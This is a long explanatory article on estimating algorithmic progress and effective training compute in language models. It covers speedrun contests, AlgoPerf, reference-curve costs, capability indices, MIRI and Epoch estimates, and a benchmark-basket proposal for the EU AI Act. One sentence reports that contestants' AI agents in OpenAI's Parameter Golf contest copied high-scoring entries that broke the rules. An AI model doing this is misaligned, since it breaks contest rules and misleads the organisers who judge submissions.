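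Reference curves are still useful for comparisons close to the measured range. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses one to convert the 2% to 4% rise in loss caused by repeated training text into wasted compute. On the Transformer curve above, a 2% rise from a loss of 3.28 is equivalent to wasting about 40% of the compute. This estimate depends on the assumed loss floor, and published floors for similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01.

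### The nanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT*, the longest-running public experiment of this kind, is a contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, another public collection of web text, as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Jordan took the target from a copy of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 that Andrej Karpathy had trained in 45 minutes on the same hardware. Contestants may change almost anything except the data. A late-2024 copy of the rules in BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* also fixes the model size at 124 million active parameters.

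According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Wang (2026) reported the latest time, 77.34 seconds, in June.

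However, training time is an imperfect measure of compute because it also depends on software and hardware. Some records came from faster software, and moving to a new version of PyTorch, the standard programming library, cut one record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), a student's account of a record from May, gives 81.8 seconds as the previous official time, but the same code took 85.9 seconds on H100s that the team had rented elsewhere. Dollar cost can differ from compute even more. Hernandez and Brown report that entrants in an older contest cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet 184-fold in less than a year, while their own count for the same target was a tenfold fall in FLOP over four years.

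In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimated the FLOP behind each speedrun record with help from AI tools and found that faster software and better use of the chips accounted for a factor of only about 1.1. He estimated that FLOP efficiency had improved about 1.6 times a year since 2019, close to the small-scale result of the retraining experiments. This rate excludes better training data because the contest holds the data constant. By his rough estimate, including the data and how developers use them would raise the total gain from a factor of about 30 to about 300. A recipe that fixes the data would attribute all of that gain to the compute multiplier.

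Two objections bear on whether such a contest could serve as a reference.

All contestants tune against the same validation text, the first 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb's validation set, as flukeskywalker notes in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*. They can't train on it, but they keep whatever changes lower the loss on it. The number of attempts has grown quickly. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that made about 10,000 runs, using some 14,000 chip-hours, in a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents cut the record from 2,990 training steps to 2,930. That version requires results to clear a statistical margin, which stops contestants from winning by repeating a run until they get a lucky result, but clearing the margin does not show that the winning settings work equally well on other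 text. The overfitting is probably small, since ten million tokens is a large sample and each run gives contestants only one number about it. Scoring the record-holding models on fresh text from the same source would test this.

Tuning to one model size is the more serious problem. The djdumpling team tried several optimizers that need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and all of them failed in a contest where training ends after about 1,450. The team also found that the last 200 steps largely decide whether a run meets the target, and that earlier contestants had adjusted that phase by hand. Jordan agreed with critics that some speedrun methods probably won't scale. But when he scaled up an October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the larger GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233 instead of $576. Gundlach found similar gains at the contest's two model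 sizes, slightly larger for the smaller model. No comparable results exist for models a thousand times larger.

The speedrun has nonetheless stayed current for more than two years, unlike OpenAI's tracker. Checking a record is cheap, since even the original 45-minute run costs about $18 at $3 per chip-hour. That run used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula. Anyone can therefore recompute this result, but it provides only one point on a reference curve.

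Larger contests require more work from their organisers. In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest to minimise loss on fixed FineWeb data, limiting the model and code to 16 megabytes and training to ten minutes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and the organisers reproduced every record themselves. They had to build an AI tool to sort submissions, partly because contestants' AI agents copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules.

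### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf comes closer to what a standards body would run. MLCommons (2021), the industry consortium behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, describes it as a competition that measures how much faster training becomes with better training algorithms and models. In the first round, entrants submitted a training algorithm, and the organisers measured how long it took on fixed hardware to reach a set score on each of eight workloads, including image recognition, speech recognition, translation and the reconstruction of medical scans. Entrants could either name a range of settings for the organisers to search or submit an algorithm that tuned itself.

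These rules address a weakness of the speedrun, because an algorithm tuned by hand for one task gains little on the other seven. In the results published in 2024, an optimizer called Distributed Shampoo won among entries with a hyperparameter search, training about 28% faster than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won among entries that tuned themselves, with a smaller gain over the baseline. These modest gains suggest that better optimizers alone would not quickly make a reference recipe obsolete. But none of the eight workloads was the pre-training of a general language model, so AlgoPerf did not provide a curve for such models either.

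Running the benchmark has involved repeated revision. Ecosyste.ms' *mlcommons/algorithmic-efficiency issues and pull requests*, a list from 2025, includes a dispute over how much time self-tuning entries should get on one image network and a proposal to give the code, leaderboard and rules a single version number. A regulator would need something like that version number from the start, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rules produced it.

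### What a public reference curve would cost

The cost of a curve depends mainly on its largest run. At an H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 6.9 million H100-hours. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's January report that he had beaten GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. This works out to a rental price of about $3 per chip-hour.

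A curve also needs smaller runs, and each size needs tuning. If each run uses about a third of the compute of the next larger one (half an order of magnitude less), all the runs together use 1.46 times as much compute as the largest. Gundlach and colleagues tuned each size by trying eight learning rates, each on 5% of the training data, which adds 40% to the compute. The whole curve then takes about twice as much compute as its largest run.

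| Largest run (FLOP) | H100-hours | Rent for that run | Rent for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $21 million | $43 million |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $210 million | $430 million |

These figures leave out staff, storage and failed runs. Utilisation usually ranges from 20% to 60%, so the single run of 10^25 FLOP would cost between $14 million (at 60%) and $42 million (at 20%). The $21 million in the table is three times Heim and Koessler's estimate.

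A university department with a grant could afford a curve up to 10^23 FLOP. A curve up to 10^25 would be a large expense for a regulator, though small compared with what leading developers spend. But the largest run has to match the effective compute of the models being tested, not their actual compute. If Meta's method for Llama 3.1 405B were three times as efficient as the reference, measuring that model's effective compute without extrapolation would take a reference run of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, costing roughly $240 million. The regulator would pay more than the developer because the reference method is less efficient.

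The cost of the reference run would also grow every year. If the compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold a year and training efficiency threefold, the reference run needed to match them grows 12- to 15-fold. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the growth in computing performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which would offset little of that increase. A public body that measured the top models directly against a frozen recipe would be priced out within a year or two. It would then have to accept extrapolation or adopt a newer recipe, and each new recipe would have to overlap with the old one to keep the two sets of figures comparable.

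Ablation studies, which Erben and colleagues suggested authorities might fund, would be cheaper. Barnett collected 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated the compute researchers had spent developing them. About half could still have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. But the compute required is rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for innovations that need substantial compute will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, or about $2 million per study at the same rental price.

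### Using open model families instead

A regulator could save most of this money if somebody else had already trained the models. Some developers publish the weights, code and training data for a family of models, as the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo, which Barnett suggests for further study. Whoever maintains a reference could score such models on any new test text without retraining them. Meta and DeepSeek have described the training of their large open-weight models at length, but outsiders can't rerun it because the companies did not release the training data.

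The models in an open family must differ only in scale for the family to serve as a reference curve. Developers who release new models every year usually change the data and the method along with the size, so a curve through successive generations would include the progress it was supposed to measure.

Families released all at once avoid this problem but can have another. EleutherAI's Pythia models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all trained on about the same 300 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, the largest model is close to the best proportion of parameters to data. The smallest trained on far too much text for its size and used about five times the compute that a well-proportioned model would need to reach the same loss. A line of loss against compute drawn through these two models is therefore too steep. If the formula holds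 for these models, a new model with an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP would appear to have only about 2.6 × 10^24. Intermediate versions saved during training would help only in part, because a model stopped halfway has not gone through the final phase, when the learning rate falls and the loss drops most.

The training data would also become part of the reference. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that compared web datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Most historical datasets were within a factor of 3 in efficiency, but the researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Two open model families with identical code but different training data could therefore give multipliers that differ several-fold.

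Combining the two approaches would probably work best. A public body could take the code and data of an open family, train its own correctly proportioned models up to about 10^23 FLOP for less than half a million dollars, and use the family's larger models to check whether the curve continues as predicted. If a large open model fell far from the curve, either the extrapolation or that model's proportions would be wrong, and the body could pay for one more run to find out which.

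## Estimates from models that have already been released

Retraining gives the cleanest measurements, but few people can pay for it at the scale of commercial models. The alternative is to use published results. Developers and independent testers have scored hundreds of models, and researchers have estimated the training compute of many of them. With both figures for enough models, analysts can estimate how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given score. But these data don't come from a controlled experiment. A new model is usually trained with more compute, different data and a better method than its predecessor, so the analyst has to decide how much of the improvement came from each.

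### A regression on text-prediction tests

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for models published between 2012 and 2023, and arrived at the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain. They gathered results for more than 400 models on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two long-established collections of English text. For about 231 of the models they had everything the analysis needed: the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then fitted a scaling law of the form

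L = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the error from having too small a model, and the second is the error from having too little data. Ho and colleagues let N and D each grow by a fixed percentage per year, so a 2020 model counts as larger and trained on more data than a 2015 model with the same real N and D. They fit the growth rates that best explain why newer models beat older ones of the same size. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the product of the two growth factors is the growth in effective compute.

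Ho and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly falls of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. Small differences in this rate become large over several years. A halving every 8.4 months gives a total fall of about 7,400-fold from 2014 to 2023, whereas the published 22,000-fold for the same years requires a halving every 7.5 months. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000-fold in the data.

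This regression uses the calendar year as a proxy for every improvement in method, so it cannot give a compute multiplier for any particular model or reliably measure progress over short periods. Because compute and methods improved together, it also does not separate their effects well. When Ho and colleagues dropped all the Transformers, the halving time barely changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval became wide enough to include methods getting worse. This work would give a regulator checking a developer's multiplier a plausible background rate for pre-training, but no information about that developer.

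### Joining benchmarks into one score

Text-prediction tests largely miss the gains from reasoning training, and most capability benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a trend over several years. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while recent models would get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test.

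They estimate a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit more capable scores 88%, and one half a unit less capable scores 12%. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one determine the distance between the two benchmarks, so an old model tested only on the easy one and a new model tested only on the hard one can be placed on the same scale. The data for this are rather sparse. Ho and colleagues had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks, about a fifth.

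The units are arbitrary. With WinoGrande's difficulty set to 0 and its slope set to 1, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

A single capability number doesn't show what a model specialises in. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, and a principal component analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that reflects this kind of specialisation. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capability once from benchmarks on which leading developers report their scores, and once from benchmarks that those developers ignore. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. This difference was not statistically significant, but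 it would double a model's effective compute on the conversion that Ho and colleagues use.

### From a score to a rate of progress

To separate compute from method, they assume that

capability = k × log F + b

where F is the training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the gain in capability from more compute. The term b is the quality of the method, since a model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability.

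The first step is to estimate k from families of models that a developer trained by one recipe at several sizes. Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 qualified, with four models each, and gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The average was 0.168. Subtracting k × log F from each model's capability then gives b. Among models that set a new record for capability when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

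The uncertainty runs from no improvement at all (1×) to 50-fold, mainly because k affects the result twice. If k is small, extra compute explains less of the models' improvement, so more is left over for b. Dividing that larger remainder by a small k then magnifies it. The Llama 2 value of k gives a fourfold rate and the Llama 3.1 value a twentyfold one. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 value but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Other reasonable choices also moved the answer:

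| How Ho and colleagues estimated the rate | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|
| Main method, excluding distilled models | 6× (1–50×) |
| Main method, including distilled models | 5× |
| Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× (3–40×) |
| Taking k from all models with compute estimates | 2.7× or 3.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× (7–40×) |
| Comparing models of similar capability directly | about 10× (2–400×) |

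The same k converts a gap between two models into a ratio of effective compute, with the Llama recipe as the reference method. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so its effective compute is e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times as large. The ratio is 190 with the Llama 2 value of k and 6,300 with the Llama 3.1 value. The method also assumes that k never changes, meaning that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this assumption, and the LSTM experiments suggest it is sometimes false.

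Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors. It sells some of the ranked models, so it has an interest in the ranking, but the code is public, and the choice that most affects the estimated rate of progress concerns Meta's models.

### Keeping the index current

Epoch AI turned the method into an ongoing product, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks and is independent of Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI holds full rights to it. The current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes contain little information. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

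Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' reports. It refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns. Epoch AI may also revisit the two anchor models. Such changes are reasonable for research but would be awkward in a legal rule, where a model could cross a threshold only because testers had scored some other model. A regulator would have to freeze one edition for as long as the rule referred to it. Separate indices cover domains such as mathematics, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using them to assess long-term trends.

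The intervals are wide relative to the pace of progress. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans more than five months of progress.

The scores in the same table may explain why the estimates of k disagree. Meta trained the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger model used ten times the compute, and it scored about 15 points higher. If Meta also trained the Llama 3.1 models on equal amounts of text, the 405-billion-parameter model used 50 times the compute of the 8-billion one but scored only 13.6 points higher, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. But the 90% interval for the 8-billion model runs from 104 to 121, and if its true score were near the bottom of that range, the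 slope for Llama 3.1 would be close to that for Llama 2. The conversion from points to compute for all the other models therefore depends on the weakest models, which few people test. Claude Fable 5 has about 7 times the effective compute of GPT-5 on the Llama 2 slope and about 36 times on the Llama 3.1 slope.

More testing of small models would narrow that range, but it would not show that each point on the index represents the same gain in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The size of a point comes from the modelling assumptions, so a straight line between points and log compute may also be partly a convention.

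According to *Epoch AI*, a third-party summary, Anthropic has adapted the code for internal use and added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results link the private data to the public data, so outsiders cannot compare Anthropic's scores with the published ones.

### Sixteen to sixty times a year

In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a much faster rate, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. Its method does not use k. The team took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score threshold (5, 10, 15 and so on), the team selected the models that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model,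 and fitted a line through those models' compute and release dates. The median rate across thresholds was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average, with weights the team set by judgement, was 57-fold. Rates at individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

The team was measuring catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first because later developers can train on the earlier model's outputs. The direct comparison in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which gave a median of about tenfold, works in nearly the same way. Ho and colleagues considered this comparison less reliable than their main method because it had so little data, but the MIRI team pointed out that the main method takes k from only twelve Llama models.

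One critic argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less compute without much improvement in the best methods. The MIRI team reran the analysis without either model. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely and depended so much on minor choices.

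The critic was right about that, and there are reasons to think the higher figure is too high. The method looks for the lowest compute estimate at each threshold, so a model whose compute has been underestimated is especially likely to set the trend. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold because the database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Newer models also use more compute when they answer. As a check, the MIRI team compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beat Qwen2.5-72B with an eleventh of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the tests. Part of the apparent saving in training compute is therefore a shift of compute from training to answering.

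The two sides made similar forecasts. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The team forecast that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic forecast 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Checking the forecasts requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, because a score of 65 on a version with different tests is a different standard.

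The estimates conflict less than their headline figures suggest. About threefold a year is reasonable for pre-training alone. The sixfold figure is for the leading models and includes improvements made after pre-training. Between 10- and 20-fold is plausible for developers who are catching up. Nobody has good evidence for a rate as high as 60-fold.

### How far a fixed reference drifts

If methods improve by a factor of r each year, a developer who matches the reference recipe's efficiency when it is published and then keeps up with the field will have a compute multiplier of √r six months later. A fixed threshold in raw FLOP will then allow √r times as much effective compute.

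| Improvement per year | Drift in six months | Compute that then achieves what 10^25 FLOP did before | Time until a tenfold drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7× | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.4× | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 16× | 4× | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60× | 7.7× | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 months |

At a rate of threefold a year, a regulator who updated the reference annually would never be off by more than a factor of 3, which is smaller than the uncertainty in k. At 16-fold a year, the reference could drift more than tenfold between updates.

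Which row applies depends on what the reference is for. A recipe that measures loss on held-out text mostly picks up pre-training improvements, so it should drift at roughly the threefold rate. A threshold meant to catch any model with a certain dangerous capability is exposed to catch-up, because developers of small models need only match what already exists. A threshold set in effective compute doesn't loosen in this way, because the reference is fixed. However, the reference run needed to match the leading models grows 24- to 30-fold a year at the sixfold rate, twice as much as at the threefold rate.

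### Months behind the frontier

Governments have so far compared models without estimating compute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests Chinese models because the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to. It fits an aggregate score to benchmark results by a method much like Epoch AI's. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task, and a 200-point lead means about three times the odds. If the weaker model solves half the tasks, one 200 points better solves about three-quarters.

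CAISI also converts its scores into months behind the frontier. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on benchmarks from five domains and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. Readers can check such a figure by finding the first model from any developer to reach the same score in Epoch AI's table. CAISI has evaluated the four Chinese models below.

| Model | Release | Index score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
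|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

The two methods agree well for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the 90% interval for its index score is consistent with a lag from 5 to more than 10 months. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, so the true lags may be longer than estimated.

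Results for a single domain are less certain. CAISI based Kimi K3's cyber score on one benchmark with 41 tasks, so the confidence interval was wider than for other models. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap has plausibly narrowed, but the two ranges overlap.

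A lag in months can be measured without a FLOP count, and it is easy to explain because the yardstick is a set of named models. Converting it to effective compute requires the disputed rates. If the best developers' compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency three- to sixfold, a model eight months behind has between a sixth and a ninth of the leader's effective compute. A month's lag is also a larger capability gap when the leaders are improving quickly. At the best models' recent pace of 14 index points a year, a model eight months behind trails by about 9 points. At 6 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for models without reasoning training, it would trail by 4 points.

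### The missing compute figures

Index scores and lags can be calculated without training compute, but a compute multiplier cannot, and developers of closed models rarely publish the figure. In a reply on the post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI researcher noted that FLOP data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. The missing data also distort estimates of progress. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level of capability earlier and perhaps with less compute, but the MIRI team had no usable compute figure for o1, so the team's trend at that level starts with Grok 3.

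Wrong compute figures also distort a trend, and errors at its two ends can compound. Suppose someone estimates the compute of an early model at twice its true value, and that of an equally capable model released two years later at half its true value. The total saving then looks four times as large as it was, and the yearly rate twice as high. The distortion is worse over shorter periods. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. An analyst who treated this as a month's progress would calculate a 5^12-fold improvement per year, or more than 200 million-fold.

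The compute estimates behind these rates stop in 2025. Epoch AI's table for 2026 gives scores and intervals for closed models such as GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but no FLOP figures, and neither the *Rosetta Stone* rate nor MIRI's uses compute for any closed model from that year. An outsider could estimate these models' effective compute, within the wide limits that k allows, but could not separate the contribution of better methods from that of spending. Observed rates of progress also come disproportionately from companies that publicly describe their training, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and closed developers may be improving at a different speed.

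## The 2025 study for the European Commission: a reference model and a basket of benchmarks

The missing compute figures matter less to a regulator who only wants to know whether a model is as capable as the leading ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them.

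In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) worked out how officials could test models for high-impact capabilities directly. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study in October 2025 as one of six by outside experts. Officials would run each model on a fixed basket of benchmarks, combine its scores into one number and compare that with a reference model's. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks, and published the benchmark weights, the threshold and the testing rules.

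### Reducing many scores to one

The method of combining scores comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families, all released by others, on eight common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising many correlated measurements in a few numbers.

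Suppose there were only two tests, and each model were a point on a graph with one score on each axis. Models that do well on one test usually do well on the other, so the points would form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that line is a single number that preserves most of the differences between models. The second component is the longest direction at right angles to the first. The calculation is the same for eight tests, although a graph with eight axes can't be drawn.

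In these data the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among models, and the first three together for about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all eight tests, so Ruan and colleagues interpreted it as general capability. Within each family whose training compute they knew, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but different families reached different levels of capability with the same compute. An observational scaling law uses the capability number in place of compute to predict scores on other, harder tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted such laws to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP). The laws predicted the other 30 models' scores on several tasks much better than compute did.

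Other researchers doubt that the first component should be called "general capability". Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, found that it is largely a proxy for model size, and that it predicts scores on new tests less well than a method that treats size separately. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the first component rises clearly with compute while the second and third stay almost flat. Neither finding is a problem for measuring effective compute, which is supposed to rise with scale, but both make the component less useful to an official who wants to know what a model can do. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that scaling differs by skill and by model family, which is a reason not to rely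 on a single number for either purpose.

### The trial calculation

The four tests in the trial were MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each), GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the five levels of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). These are the results for nine of the 33 models, with test scores in per cent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
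|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 93.9 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 15.2 | −1.75 |
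| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues first standardised the scores. For each test they subtracted the average of all the models and divided by the spread (the standard deviation), so that a test with widely scattered scores would not dominate. They then calculated the first principal component. It gave the four tests almost equal shares, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro, and accounted for 69% of the variation, less than in the earlier study. Converted back to raw scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, the result is

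score = 2.60 P + 3.27 G + 2.30 M + 1.98 H − 5.25

where P is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA Diamond, M on MATH level 5 and H on HumanEval.

GPQA Diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it were closest together, and dividing by a smaller spread makes each point count for more. The constant sets the average of the 33 models to zero.

For GPT-4o the four products are 1.91, 1.44, 1.09 and 1.79, which add up to 6.23. Subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. With unrounded weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues got 0.993, and they used 0.99 as the threshold because they had chosen GPT-4o as the reference model, purely for illustration. The published formula, with its rounded weights, therefore puts GPT-4o just below the threshold based on its own score. Publishing the weights to another digit or two would fix that.

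Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B does not, although Meta trained it with almost four times the 10^25 FLOP at which the AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 easily exceeds it, although even its later version, V3.2-Exp, used only an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The two rules classify both models differently because the formula measures capability relative to GPT-4o, not compute.

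Some of the data are plainly wrong, and Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Llama 2 7B supposedly beat OpenAI's o1-preview on the hardest mathematics problems while scoring 8% on MMLU-Pro. Its mathematics score may be one of the few missing entries that they filled with statistical estimates. Such errors affect the averages, spreads and weights applied to every other model, but here they matter little, since a plain average of the four raw scores puts the top 20 models in the same order as the formula.

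### A simpler version and a cheaper one

That result supports Hobbhahn and colleagues' simplified alternative, which rescales every test to run from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights are either nearly equal, as the principal component suggests, or chosen by the regulator. They expected this version to lose very little accuracy. It is probably the better choice for a legal rule, because it is also easier to explain and, if the regulator fixes the weights, a model's score does not change when testers add other models to the table.

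Another variant saves money by testing in tiers. Models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro are exempt. The rest take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, and only those that score at least 40% and 45% respectively take the remaining, more expensive tests. In the trial, the first step would have exempted 19 of the 33 models, and the second would have exempted three more if failing either mark is enough. All nine models that meet the final threshold would have been among the remaining 11. In a companion study, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend a similar filter that reserves costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

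### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data in various ways and used Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings, to measure how much the ranking changed. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and 0 if half of them swap. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.913 means that 23 pairs swapped.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
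|---|---|
| Random error in every score, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| The same, 5 points | 0.913 |
| The same, 10 points | 0.818 |
| One test removed | 0.913 to 0.932 |
| Two tests removed | 0.799 to 0.883 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.978 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.813 |

(For an error of 10 points the study prints both 0.7208 and 0.8182, but only the second corresponds to a whole number of swapped pairs.)

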